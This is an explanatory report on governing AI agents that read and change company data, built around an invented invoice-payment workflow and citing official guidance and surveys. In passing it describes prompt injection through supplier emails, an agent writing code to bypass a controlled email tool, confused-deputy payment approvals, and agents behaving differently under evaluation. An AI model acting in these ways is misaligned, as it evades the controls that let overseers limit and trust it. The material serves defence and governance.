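# Governing AI agents that read and change an organisation's data with limited human oversight

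## What an agentic workflow is and why it is hard to govern

An AI agent is a language model that works in a software loop. It plans a step, acts through other software, observes the result and repeats until the task ends. An agentic workflow is a business process in which one or more agents choose at least some of the steps while the process runs. Organisations use these workflows for office work that involves several systems, such as reading documents, looking up records, making entries and sending messages. Often nobody reviews each step. Governing such a workflow means setting limits on what the agents do, enforcing those limits, and finding and repairing what went wrong. That job falls mainly on the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system, rather than the company that made it.

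### The agent loop

A language model by itself only takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a mailbox or change a ledger. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, uses the word harness for the software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back as new input. It uses scaffold for the further software that supplies tools, memory and planning aids. A tool call is a request the agent makes to another system, such as a database query, a file edit or an email. A connector is the software that gives the agent access to a particular data store or application, such as the company's mail server. Memory is whatever the software keeps from earlier steps or tasks and later gives back to the model as input.

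*AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) splits one turn of the loop into five steps. An agent that handles incoming invoices, for example, receives an observation (a new email with an attachment), retrieves relevant stored material (this supplier sends scanned images), proposes an action (run text recognition on the attachment), submits the proposal to a check, and executes the tool call. The result changes both the outside system and the agent's memory, and the next turn starts from there. The check matters most for governance because something other than the model can still block the action at that point. Language models do not come with this check, so the deployer or the agent's vendor has to build it.

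An automation script can do some of the same work as an agent, but its programmer fixed the steps and their order in advance, so an auditor can read the code and work out what the script will do with a given input. If an invoice has an unfamiliar layout, the script may stop or misread it, while an agent can try another way to find the number. A chatbot differs from an agent in that it produces an answer and a person decides what to do with it.

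Reid and colleagues call a system an agent only if it has the loop, but they note that chess engines and rule-based automation also have loops, so the loop alone does not distinguish agents from older systems. Agents are new in that a general-purpose language model chooses the next step. By this test, a customer-service chatbot that looks up orders and issues refunds on its own is an agent, whatever its vendor calls it. A product sold as an agent is a script if it consults a language model only once, at a fixed point in a fixed sequence.

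Larger jobs may involve several agents. An agent called an orchestrator divides up the work and assigns parts of it to sub-agents. A handoff is the message or record by which one agent passes work to another. People may configure every sub-agent beforehand, but some systems can also create new ones while a task runs, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote in 2026 with the cyber security agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

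### An invoice workflow

Consider an invented company that receives 2,000 supplier invoices a day. All figures about it are illustrative. An intake agent reads email and contracts, a matching agent reads the ledger (the company's book of accounts) and the supplier records, and a payment agent updates records and queues payments. An orchestrator assigns the work. Each invoice takes 12 tool calls, which the three sub-agents might divide like this:

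| Agent | Calls per invoice | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake agent | 4 | the email; the attached invoice; the list of contracts with the supplier; the contract in force | none |
| Matching agent | 4 | the supplier record; the purchase order; the delivery entry in the ledger; earlier invoices from the same supplier | none |
| Payment agent | 4 | the payment queue, to look for a duplicate | the invoice entry in the ledger; the balance in the supplier record; the new payment in the queue |

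In an illustrative example, an agentic workflow that handles 2,000 invoices in a day makes 24,000 tool calls, 18,000 to read data and 6,000 to write it. A clerk who opened one invoice in every hundred would see 20 invoices and 240 of the calls.

The example is realistic. Reid and colleagues list turning submitted documents into structured information among the jobs that firms already give to agents, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a scenario in which a procurement agent has access to financial systems, email and contracts. Yet the same agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A workflow that can send the company's money to a bank account hardly meets that description, so the company must either depart from the advice or keep the agents from making payments.

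### Five properties that earlier software lacked

An agent's execution path is the sequence of steps it has taken on a task. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue that five properties distinguish agents from the systems for which organisations designed their existing controls. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, and two of its three authors list a company, Kyvvu B.V., as an affiliation. The five properties are fairly easy to test against a case.

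Non-determinism means that the same agent can take different paths on the same task. If the matching agent gets one invoice twice, it may search for the purchase order by number in the first run and by supplier name and amount in the second, and the second search may return a different order. A successful test before launch therefore covers only one of many possible paths, and nobody can certify that the agent will always behave that way.

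In an agentic workflow, the model chooses at runtime which systems to call, in what order and with what arguments, whereas in conventional automation the programmer decides this in advance. The model bases these choices on what earlier calls returned, so the wording of a supplier's email can affect which records the agent opens next. This makes agents vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in the material it reads as an instruction.

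Paths also vary in length. We assumed 12 calls per invoice to simplify the arithmetic, but an invoice with a missing purchase order might take 40 calls and a clean one 8. Kaptein and colleagues report seeing paths that range from a handful of steps to thousands. A deployer cannot know in advance how many actions its checks will have to cover.

Self-modification is possible when an agent can run code. The agent can then write new functions, alter its own prompts or create tools that persist after the task. In the paper's example, an agent writes a helper function that sends email directly, bypassing the email tool that the organisation controls. The approved list of tools then no longer covers everything the agent can use.

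Agents can together commit a violation that neither commits alone. Kaptein and colleagues imagine a financial institution with an information barrier between its advisory and trading sides. The advisory agent reads confidential data on a pending deal, then passes a task to the trading agent. The trading agent's reply may contain information related to the deal, and the advisory agent then holds both that information and the restricted data. Someone who inspected each agent's steps separately would find nothing wrong.

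Most deployed agents have three of the five properties: non-determinism, runtime tool choice and variable length. These result from the loop, though a deployer can limit all three by giving the agent few tools and a short task. Self-modification is, in the paper's words, "emerging rather than universal", because most agents now used in companies cannot execute code without constraint. The invoice company can rule it out, because its agents don't need to write programs to read, match and pay invoices.

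The evidence on how agents interact is mixed. Kaptein and colleagues treat delegation between agents as an ordinary feature. Reid and colleagues, after consulting people at marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, found in mid-2026 that agents were rarely designed to coordinate. Organisations had several agents but did not connect them, except in coding tools, where one agent assigns sub-tasks to others working in parallel. Agents could also interact without anyone planning it, through shared documents and calendars. Some narrowly scoped customer-facing systems did pass work between agents, but in stages, often with only one agent active at a time and the full original context included in the handoff. The invoice workflow is staged in roughly this way. Reid and colleagues consulted only a selection of firms, but their findings deserve more weight than a theoretical paper as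 evidence of what companies run.

### Reading and writing

Tool calls that read data go wrong in different ways from tool calls that write it. A bad read can disclose data. If the matching agent opens the wrong supplier's record, that supplier's prices enter the text the model works from and can then appear in anything the workflow produces later, such as a handoff, a log entry or the reference line of a payment that a rival supplier will see. The read changes no records in the company's systems, so the mistake may go unnoticed.

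A bad write changes records that others rely on. If the payment agent overwrites a supplier's bank details while updating the balance, later payments will also be misdirected. Staff who handle the supplier's complaint will see the same wrong record, as will any agent that reads it later.

Xu grades actions by how reversible they are and how much they affect. Read-only queries rank as low risk, while writes, software deployments and payments rank as high risk and call for extra verification or human confirmation. This is a sensible default, but it understates the danger of reads, because a company can correct a ledger entry but can't undo a competitor's learning its prices. Kaptein and colleagues also point out that a database read and an email can each be harmless on their own, but an email to an outsider straight after the read may be a leak. Judging whether an agent's read access is safe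 therefore requires knowing where that agent can write.

### How many organisations run agents

Nobody has a good count of agent use. The most recent figures specifically on agents come from McKinsey, a consultancy with an interest in the subject because it advises companies on adopting AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey of 1,719 people conducted between 4 May and 8 June 2026. Among respondents at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

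These figures are shares of respondents, and large organisations are overrepresented among them. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that respondents come from 97 nations and that 36% work for organisations above the billion-dollar mark. No economy has close to that proportion of firms that large. The figures are lower within any single function. The share of respondents who report scaling agents is highest in IT, at 12%, followed by knowledge management at 11%, and lowest in manufacturing, at 3%.

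Government statisticians draw better samples, but most of them ask about AI in general:

- In the United States, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use at between 17% and 20% of businesses from December 2025 to May 2026, from a nationally representative survey that the bureau repeats every two weeks.
- In the United Kingdom, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that about 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI in June 2026, up from about 12% in September 2023. Its list of technologies has entries for language models and image processing but none for agents.
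- In Canada, Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) gives 19.2% for the second quarter of 2026, against 12.2% a year before. It does have a category for "virtual agents or chat bots", which lumps together the two things that matter most to keep apart.

One government survey, *AI Adoption Research* (2026) from the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), did ask about agents separately. It is based on 3,500 telephone interviews with private businesses with at least five employees, weighted by size and sector. Some 16% used AI, and 7% of those used agentic AI, or about 1% of all businesses. The interviews took place from February to May 2025, which is old for data in this field. In 100 longer follow-up interviews, very few businesses could define how agentic AI worked, so the 7% may be too high or too low.

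All such figures depend heavily on method. The Census survey's figure for American firms rises from 18% to 32% when weighted by employment, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). The ONS cites a survey of senior executives that gives 78% for American firms. The wording of the questions also matters. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that in November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking about AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about any business function, so a comparison across that date needs care.

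*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners who build agents. Of the 111 who reported what stage their systems had reached, 82% said production or a pilot. This is not an adoption rate, because the survey included only people who build agents, but it indicates that many projects have got past the prototype stage. Taken together, the figures suggest that agents are no longer unusual in very large companies. The share of ordinary businesses using them is probably well above the 1% of early 2025, but nobody has measured it properly since.

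### The questions a governance scheme must answer

Before the first payment goes out, the invoice company has six things to settle.

1. What may each agent do? Least privilege, the rule that an account gets only the permissions its task needs, would bar the intake agent from writing anywhere. Ordinary permissions cannot usually express a rule like "no payment within a day of a change of bank details". For that the company needs a policy engine, which is software outside the agent that checks each proposed action against the organisation's rules.

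2. As whom does it act? A principal is the person or organisation on whose authority an agent acts, and delegation passes a task, with some of that authority, to an agent or from one agent to another. The danger is the confused deputy: a program with high privileges that someone without them induces to use them on their behalf. In the procurement scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and through it approves payments. The logs look legitimate, because the agent's own trusted identity is on every entry.

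3. On which data? The intake agent needs one contract per invoice. The connector may open the whole contract store, including contracts that have nothing to do with suppliers.

4. Who checks? An approval checkpoint is a point at which the workflow waits for a person to allow or refuse an action. In the DSIT survey 67% of businesses using AI reported significant human input or checking, but most of them were using it to process or generate text, which is a far cry from 24,000 tool calls a day. Automation bias, the tendency of people to accept an automated output without checking it enough, weakens the checks that do take place.

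5. What goes on record? A trace is the recorded sequence of an agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs and handoffs. When the company pays the wrong amount, the trace is what allows an investigator to tell whether the intake agent misread the invoice or the matching agent picked the wrong order.

6. How does the company undo errors? An accountant can reverse a ledger entry with a second entry. Removing a payment from the queue is just as easy until the bank has sent the money, and after that the company depends on the bank and on whoever received it.

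## Deciding which tasks and actions an agent may take

Before the invoice company gives an agent any access, someone has to decide what the agent is for and which actions it may take. A workable order is to choose the use case, name an owner, enter the agent in a register, list its data and tools, sort its actions into classes, decide how much it may do without human involvement, and test the agent. The company then widens or narrows the agent's scope based on the evidence.

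Two pieces of official guidance cover these steps. One is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency. The law firm Baker McKenzie dates the first version to January 2026. Version 1.5 followed on 20 May and drew on feedback from more than 60 companies. Under the framework, organisations should assess and limit the risks beforehand, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and enable people to use agents responsibly. These four dimensions form a cycle, so an organisation that finds an anomaly in operation returns to its risk assessment.

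The other document is the guide by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, six cyber agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. It recommends much the same procedure as the Singapore framework, but it also says that agents should do only low-risk, non-sensitive work, which the Singapore framework does not.

### Choosing the use case

The company should first ask whether it needs an agent. IMDA notes that fixed, rule-based workflows suit some jobs better, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest that an organisation might drop a repetitive task of little value. If a supplier sends invoices in a standard electronic format with a valid purchase order number, a script can match them to orders. The agents are worth their risk only for invoices that a script can't handle because they are scanned, oddly laid out or missing the number.

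For the jobs that remain, IMDA defines risk in the usual way, as a function of how likely a failure is and how bad it would be. It lists five factors for each, and access to external systems appears under both. Applied to the invoice workflow, they come out like this:

| Factor | What raises the risk | The invoice workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Impact: domain | Little tolerance for error | High: it handles payments |
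| Impact: sensitive data | Personal or confidential data, especially with lasting memory | High: prices, contracts, bank details |
| Impact: external systems | Data can leak out, or requests can disrupt others | Moderate: the payment queue leads to a bank |
| Impact: scope of actions | Writing as well as reading; many tools | Moderate: three kinds of write |
| Impact: reversibility | Changes that are hard to undo | High once the bank has sent the money |
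| Likelihood: autonomy | The agent defines its own workflow | Moderate: the stages have a fixed order |
| Likelihood: task complexity | Many steps, or much analysis at each | Moderate: about 12 calls |
| Likelihood: external systems | Exposure to untrusted material | High: anyone can email an invoice |
| Likelihood: outside provider | Little visibility into a vendor's agent | Depends on whether the company buys or builds |
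| Likelihood: system complexity | Several agents that interact or loop | Moderate: four agents, working in stages |

The framework has no scale for these factors and no rule for combining them, so two assessors could fill in the last column differently. The list is still useful because it shows which risks the company can reduce through design. The company can give the agent fewer tools and set a fixed order for the stages, although it cannot make payments tolerant of error.

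IMDA also recommends threat modelling, in which assessors work out how an attacker might compromise the system, and taint tracing, in which they map how untrusted data moves through it. In the invoice workflow, text from a stranger's email enters at the intake agent and can pass through two handoffs to the agent that queues payments. Tracing this path shows why the workflow must take bank account numbers from the supplier record and never from the invoice.

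Some risk remains after every such measure, and the organisation has to decide whether it can accept it. Refusal should be a real option. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), an evaluation framework by a single independent author, lists the possible decisions as approve, restrict, remediate, reject or continue monitoring.

### Naming an owner and keeping a register

Reid and colleagues argue that an identifiable person should be accountable for each agent's actions, the business process it carries out and the guardrails around it. At the invoice company, this person should probably be the head of accounts payable, who knows what a wrong payment looks like and has the authority to stop the workflow. The engineers who built the agents are a worse choice because they can tell whether the software runs but not whether a supplier's terms make sense.

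The accounting firm PwC's Singapore office told IMDA how it divides responsibility for a system that drafts sections of internal reports. A use case owner confirms that the job is appropriate and remains accountable for it. A technology risk team advises on controls, an internal AI team builds and monitors the application, and subject specialists review each draft before anyone relies on it. A company that buys its agents should also set out the vendor's obligations in the contract. If the vendor can't offer features such as logs of tool calls, IMDA suggests looking for an alternative or giving the agent a smaller job.

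A register lists every agent an organisation runs. IMDA wants a central system to issue and track all agent identities and their permissions, partly to prevent "agent sprawl", the uncontrolled growth in the number of agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that staff should periodically compare the register with the agents actually running, and that the organisation's systems should deny access to any agent not in it. Without that restriction, an agent from a forgotten pilot project can keep reading contracts for months.

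Sure suggests that the record list supported tasks, prohibited tasks, kinds of data, tools, users, business owners, dependencies on other systems and a risk class. The company should add the model version and the date of the last test, because both will matter when something changes. For the payment agent, the entry might permit "record matched invoices and queue payments" and prohibit "change supplier bank details". A purpose such as "support the finance team" would be useless, because no test could show that the agent had exceeded it.

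It is unclear how many organisations keep registers, name owners or write down limits. The adoption surveys in the previous section count who uses agents, and the British figure on human checking doesn't cover any of these practices. Singapore's case studies don't show how common the practices are either, because organisations volunteered them.

### Listing data and tools

The owner then writes down what each agent needs for its job. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, meaning the actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, meaning how far it can decide for itself how to reach a goal. The two can vary independently, so an agent that can search every company file but change none has little action-space for writing and may still have a lot of autonomy.

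IMDA proposes three kinds of limit. The organisation should restrict the tools and systems the agent can reach, for example by withholding web search from a coding assistant that already has the current documentation. It should give the agent a standard operating procedure to follow instead of letting it define every step. It should also limit how far a malfunction can spread, by having a way to take the agent offline and by running risky work such as code execution in a closed environment.

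The framework recommends enforcing limits in software over writing them in the agent's instructions. If the intake agent is only told not to open employment contracts, it can still open them, whereas removing the contracts from its connector prevents this. The technical means of removing them fall under identities and permissions.

A list of tools restricts an agent only if each tool is narrow. IMDA points to computer use agents, which operate a browser and a screen as a person would. Such an agent has only one tool on its list, but that tool lets it do everything a member of staff could do with the same login. The invoice company should therefore give its agents separate functions, such as "find purchase order by number", and no access to the accounting program's ordinary screens.

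### Sorting actions into classes

One agent can perform both harmless and dangerous actions, so a single risk rating for the whole agent is too coarse. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to classify actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to choose safeguards for each class.

Dayos, an enterprise automation company based in Singapore, gave IMDA the most detailed example. It replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent that reads every internal request. Before launch, staff scored each type of ticket on three questions: how bad a mistake would be, whether the company could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores produced three tiers:

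- About 60% of tickets, including password resets, access requests and status inquiries, went into the lowest tier. The agent proposes a solution, the employee who raised the ticket confirms it or objects, and no engineer takes part. A reviewer audits a sample every two weeks.
- About 30%, such as corrections to the links between systems, went into the middle tier. The agent checks logs, identifies a probable cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve.
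- The remaining 10% are production deployments, security changes and permission modifications. The agent does not touch them.

Dayos reports that retiring the old system took 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. Dayos sells the platform on which it built the agent. Its account includes no error rates, so it shows how a company can draw up tiers but not whether these tiers are right.

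There is reason to doubt the lowest one. The employee who requests a solution also confirms it, which is a poor check if an impostor raised the ticket. Dayos can reverse a password reset, but an intruder may already have read data by then. It is also unclear how an access request, which the agent may settle alone, differs from a permission modification, which it must not handle.

The invoice company can class its own actions by sensitivity, reversibility and effect on outsiders:

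| Action | Sensitivity | Can the company undo it? | External effect | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read this invoice, its purchase order and this supplier's record | High | No, if the data leaks | None by itself | Automatic |
| Read contracts with anyone else | High | No, if the data leaks | None by itself | Forbidden |
| Write the invoice entry in the ledger | Moderate | Yes, with a second entry | None | Automatic |
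| Update the supplier's balance | Moderate | Yes | None | Automatic |
| Queue a payment that matches the order and is below a set amount | High | Yes, until release | None until release | Automatic |
| Queue any other payment | High | Yes, until release | None until release | Approval |
| Release the day's queue to the bank | High | Barely | Money leaves the company | Approval |
| Change a supplier's bank details | High | The record, but not payments already sent | Misdirects later payments | Forbidden |
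| Email a supplier | Moderate | No | Direct | Forbidden |
| Delete ledger entries or logs | High | Perhaps, from a backup | None | Forbidden |

The reads in the first row run automatically only because the agents have almost no way of sending data out. If someone later gives the intake agent an email tool to ask suppliers about missing order numbers, the company has to reclassify those reads.

Suppose that 5% of invoices are above the limit or fail to match. A clerk then approves 100 payments a day, which takes five hours at three minutes each. Of the 6,000 daily writes, 5,900 go through without anyone checking them individually. The person who releases the queue could stop a bad payment but will see only a long list, so preventing bad payments depends mostly on the amount limit and the matching requirement.

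### Setting autonomy and checkpoints

IMDA describes four levels of human involvement. At the first and most restrictive, a person approves every action the agent proposes. At the second, the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as before any payment, and the person can take over at any time. At the third, it needs approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount, or when there is a failure. At the fourth, the agent works alone and people may audit its work afterwards.

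An organisation would do better to assign these levels to actions than to whole agents. The payment agent would work at the fourth level when it writes to the ledger and at the third when it queues payments. Releasing the queued payments would stay at the most restrictive level.

IMDA lists approval checkpoints for high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, and for irreversible ones, such as permanent deletion, sending communications and making payments. It also lists them for unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a system outside its normal work, and for thresholds that users set for themselves. A request for approval should be short and make the risk clear. The reviewer may need to edit the agent's plan for a complicated task, and the organisation can require a written reason for a high-risk action. The system should refuse an action if no reviewer is reachable, or if the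 action is new and no approval rule covers it.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that system designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when an action needs approval. An agent that mistook a forged invoice for a routine one would also see no need to escalate it.

Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that sells privacy infrastructure, runs its own payroll with an agent, a case closer to the invoice workflow. The company told IMDA that its human resources director issues a digital authorisation before each monthly run. The authorisation sets which employee records the agent may use, the rates for government contributions, the limits on expense claims and a ceiling for the total bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin. Protected hardware checks every action against these terms, and blocks and logs anything outside them. The agent works with reference codes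 and never receives salary figures or account numbers.

Terminal 3's method replaces many small approvals with one decision about the boundaries of the whole run. The invoice company could copy it by setting a daily ceiling on the payment queue. However, a ceiling would not stop money going to the wrong recipient, because the total would be unchanged. Terminal 3 has a commercial interest in the design, and its account contains no figures on errors or blocked actions.

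### Testing, then widening or narrowing the scope

Tests of an agent have to cover how it works as well as what it produces. IMDA wants organisations to check whether the agent completes the task, whether it follows policy and asks for approval when it should, whether it calls the right tools with the right inputs in the right order, and how it handles errors. They should repeat the tests, vary the inputs slightly, and test agents both individually and together.

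Checking only that an agent completes its task is too weak a test, as a trial by Google and three Singapore government bodies showed. The agent filled in applications for social assistance using information that included personal details the application did not need. In a significant number of cases it entered those details, an error that a check for complete forms would have missed. Its logged reasoning sometimes described the details as relevant and sometimes included the assumption that it had to use everything it received.

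Laboratory tests can't cover everything an agent will encounter in a live mailbox, so both documents recommend expanding in stages. IMDA suggests starting with trained users, a few vetted tools or low-risk internal systems. GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital public services, reported doing this with coding agents. It introduced Windsurf and the agent mode of GitHub Copilot in October 2025, and added Claude Code in April 2026. In the first phase, only GovTech employees could use the agents, and only on non-critical systems that held less data. They also could not use MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools.

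During that phase GovTech built central logging and a controlled route to approved MCP servers, and had testers attack the safeguards. The second phase, which was just beginning in May 2026, extends access to developers in other agencies and later to vendors and contractors. Based on experience, GovTech also now allows developers to let an agent run certain commands inside a sandbox, a closed area on the computer, without constant requests for approval. The account is again self-reported and gives no measured threshold that the first phase had to meet before the second could start.

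The invoice company should set such thresholds in advance. It might first let agents only propose entries for 50 long-standing suppliers, then let them write to the ledger, and finally let them queue payments. It would move the workflow back a stage after a single payment to an unapproved account. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners likewise want continuous evaluation to decide when an agent gains or loses access.

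Changes to the system can also invalidate earlier evidence. IMDA lists model updates, modified tools, shifts in the business, poorer performance and new regulation as triggers for a review. It would allow a lighter review for minor changes, such as prompt refinements, but says a model update may need a full review. The lighter review should still include rerunning the tests, because a reworded prompt can change how an agent treats every invoice.

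### Should agents be confined to low-risk tasks?

The main argument for the Five Eyes restriction is that the available tests are weak. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, that small changes of wording can alter test results, and that tests only partly reproduce real conditions. Security tools and standards for agents are also immature. If an organisation can't verify that a payment agent is safe, it should choose tasks where errors would do little harm. Until methods improve, the agencies put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

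Taken literally, though, the restriction rules out a great deal, because almost any useful office workflow touches confidential email, customer records or prices. The Bank of Singapore, a subsidiary of the bank OCBC, told IMDA that it uses agents to draft memos on the source of customers' wealth from tax filings and property documents. These data are about as sensitive as any a bank holds. A ban based on data sensitivity would exclude this system, even though the agents start only when a set workflow triggers them, they make no decisions, and staff validate the result.

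Reid and colleagues see a similar drawback in tight limits generally, which restrict organisations to narrow, procedural uses. They add that the uses for highly autonomous agents that interact with the outside world are not yet clear, so some of the value lost through caution is speculative.

The guide is also less strict in its details than in its headline advice. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners explain how to handle high-impact actions, which suggests that they expect agents to be involved in some of them. They call for human approval before an agent deletes critical records, and for both human approval and agreement among several agents before high-stakes actions. The guide is best read as advising organisations to start with low-risk work, and to go further only with strong reasons and with people at the critical steps.

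Neither position is supported by good quantitative evidence. The agencies illustrate their warnings with hypothetical scenarios, while Singapore's examples come from organisations with a strong incentive to present themselves well. The decision should therefore depend on how much harm a mistake could do. The invoice company can justify letting agents prepare payments because staff can still correct the queue. Letting them release money would risk the company's funds on the strength of tests that the agencies consider unreliable. Even letting agents prepare payments departs from the guide, since contracts and bank details are sensitive, so the company should record this choice and who made it.

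### When nobody can list what the agent might do

The procedure so far assumes that somebody can write the table of actions. This is easy for the invoice workflow but close to impossible for a general "digital worker" that has a mailbox, a browser and permission to help with whatever comes up. Reid and colleagues describe how this stalls projects. Conventional risk management requires assessors to examine each new activity before launch, with its scope fully listed, but a broad agent's scope cannot be fully listed and its behaviour varies from run to run. Assessors refuse to approve what they cannot characterise, so many projects never get beyond the experimental stage. The usual remedy is to narrow the agent's scope until it fits the conventional procedure.

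Reid and colleagues suggest two possible alternatives, without test results for either. One is to approve the agent's plans instead of the agent. The assessor then has a concrete list of steps to judge, which solves the original difficulty for that task. This suits large, infrequent jobs. If the invoice company wanted an agent to merge duplicate supplier records once a quarter, the head of accounts payable could read the plan, strike out doubtful merges and let the rest proceed.

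Having a person approve each plan is impractical for routine work. At one minute per plan, 2,000 invoices a day would need more than 33 hours of reading. Plans also go out of date. If a purchase order turns out to be missing at step five, the agent must either stop for a new approval or take steps nobody approved. Reid and colleagues themselves note that what a model writes about its strategy can differ from what it then does, so software outside the agent would have to restrict it to the approved steps.

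Ant International, a payments company, told IMDA about a trial that reduces the number of approvals people must give. A user describes a goal in plain language, an agent builder drafts a procedure, and the two revise it until the user confirms it. The builder then converts the procedure into code that can run repeatedly. One approval covers thousands of runs, but the agent loses much of its freedom, and the result more closely resembles the automation scripts that agents were meant to improve on.

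The other idea from Reid and colleagues is to treat the agent like an apprentice or a new employee and let evidence of its fitness build up over time. GovTech's phases and the Five Eyes advice on graduated autonomy already work partly in this way. The difficulty is that a clean record provides limited evidence. By a standard statistical rule, if n independent trials produce no failure, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. A clerk who checks 20 invoices a day needs 100 days to check 2,000. If all of them are correct, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.15%, or three wrong invoices a day for an agent that processes 2,000 a day. This calculation also assumes that the clerk misses nothing, the sample is random and the agent stays the same throughout. The last assumption fails when the model is updated, and the old record is a poor guide if an attacker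 sends a kind of invoice the agent has never seen.

An apprentice's record covers one person, whose mistakes affect one desk. Software agents run as many copies of a single specification, and Reid and colleagues warn that one flaw can repeat identically across all of them. They also object to comparing agents with apprentices because nobody can sanction an AI or hold it answerable, so dismissal and liability do not deter it as they might deter a careless employee. The company can discipline the head of accounts payable for widening the agent's scope too soon, which keeps a person answerable, though perhaps for a failure that person had no practical way to foresee.

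## Giving agents identities and permissions

A list of permitted actions restricts an agent only if the ledger, the contract store and the payment queue can identify which agent is calling and whom it is working for. Authentication establishes who the caller is, and authorisation determines what that caller may do. If the payment agent logs in with a clerk's account, the ledger can't give it fewer rights than the clerk has.

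### Three ways to log in

An agent can log in with a user's own credentials, with a service account (an account for software) that it shares with other agents, or with its own identity on behalf of a named user. Suppose a clerk asks the payment agent whether a payment is in the queue. The request looks different to the queue in each case:

| Login | Caller that the payment queue sees | Rights that apply |
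|---|---|---|
| The clerk's credentials | The clerk | Everything the clerk may do |
| A shared service account | "Finance automation" | Everything that any of the agents needs |
| The agent's own identity | The payment agent, acting for the clerk | Whatever the company allows this agent to do for this clerk |

People commonly lend their credentials to agents, according to *Back to the Future*, a post by two identity specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This takes no setup, but an agent that processes invoices with a clerk's credentials can do everything the clerk can do, including things that have nothing to do with invoices. If a record disappears, no one can tell from the system's logs whether the clerk or the agent deleted it. An agent that runs on an employee's computer under the employee's account creates the same problem, as does one that operates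 a browser as a person would. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, which Tobin South prepared for the OpenID Foundation (2025), an identity standards body, points out that an agent operating a browser this way also bypasses the usual controls on connections between programs.

A shared service account at least separates software from people. But the account needs the combined rights of every agent that uses it, so the intake agent, which reads strangers' emails, could also queue payments. Requests made through the account also don't identify the person the agent is acting for, so a clerk could use the agent to see records that the clerk's own login would not open. Service accounts often rely on an API key, a fixed string of characters that works like a password. NIST warns that anyone who holds the key can use it, and that organisations often leave keys unprotected in configuration files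 and logs.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that each agent have its own identity with its own cryptographic keys. The company can then set the payment agent's rights separately and withdraw them without affecting the other agents. Older software is an obstacle, because an accounting program that recognises only usernames can't process a request that names both an agent and a user. The OpenID Foundation suggests placing a gateway in front of such a program to check the modern credential and swap it for the old-style key. The program's log will then show only that key, so the gateway has to record which agent and user made each request.

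### What an agent may do for a given person

An agent that works for someone should be able to do only what the requester is allowed to do, the agent is allowed to do and the task needs. Suppose a clerk at a company gives an agent a task. If the company didn't apply the clerk's limits, the clerk could use the agent to reach records the clerk isn't allowed to see. If it didn't apply the agent's limits, the agent could use any of the clerk's rights that the task needs, even those the company has withheld from the agent. If it didn't limit the agent to what the task needs, the agent could open any record that both it and the clerk are allowed to open.

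Suppose the invoice company has 1,500 suppliers and one clerk looks after 150 of them. The clerk can read everything about those 150 but can't queue payments. The payment agent can read the whole payment queue and add to it. The clerk asks the agent why Harlow Paper, one of the 150, hasn't been paid.

| Action | Clerk may? | Payment agent may? | Task needs it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read Harlow Paper's entries in the payment queue | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
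| Read queue entries for the clerk's other 149 suppliers | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Read queue entries for the remaining 1,350 suppliers | No | Yes | No | Refused |
| Read Harlow Paper's delivery entry in the ledger | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Queue a payment to Harlow Paper | No | Yes | No | Refused |

The payment agent finds no payment to Harlow Paper in the queue. The delivery entry might explain why, but the payment agent doesn't have the right to open it and shouldn't gain that right just to answer one question. The matching agent already has that right, so the orchestrator can assign that part of the question to the matching agent. The same rule applies, with the matching agent's rights as A.

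When several people will read an agent's answer, the rule must also account for what each of them is allowed to see. The OpenID Foundation gives the example of a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a chat channel. The officer is allowed to see salary data, so the agent could retrieve it and reveal it to colleagues who are not. The agent should use only the permissions that everyone in the channel shares, but agents have no standard way to work these out.

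Most invoices arrive without a request from any employee. The supplier who sent the email does not count as the requester, because a supplier has no rights in the company's systems to pass on. The agents instead act on standing authority from the head of accounts payable, which the company can record as a fixed R. With R fixed, T matters more. For a Harlow Paper invoice, T should cover only Harlow Paper's records, but a forger may have put that name on the invoice. The company should therefore check the sender's address against the supplier record before giving any agent access to that supplier's data.

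### Delegated access, step by step

Companies usually put such a rule into practice through OAuth, a standard that gives one application limited access to another without the user's password. OAuth relies on tokens, pieces of data that software presents to a system as proof of its permissions. An authorisation server issues them, and in a company this server is normally part of the system through which staff already sign in. The clerk's question would involve these steps:

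1. The clerk signs in and asks the question, which goes to the orchestrator.
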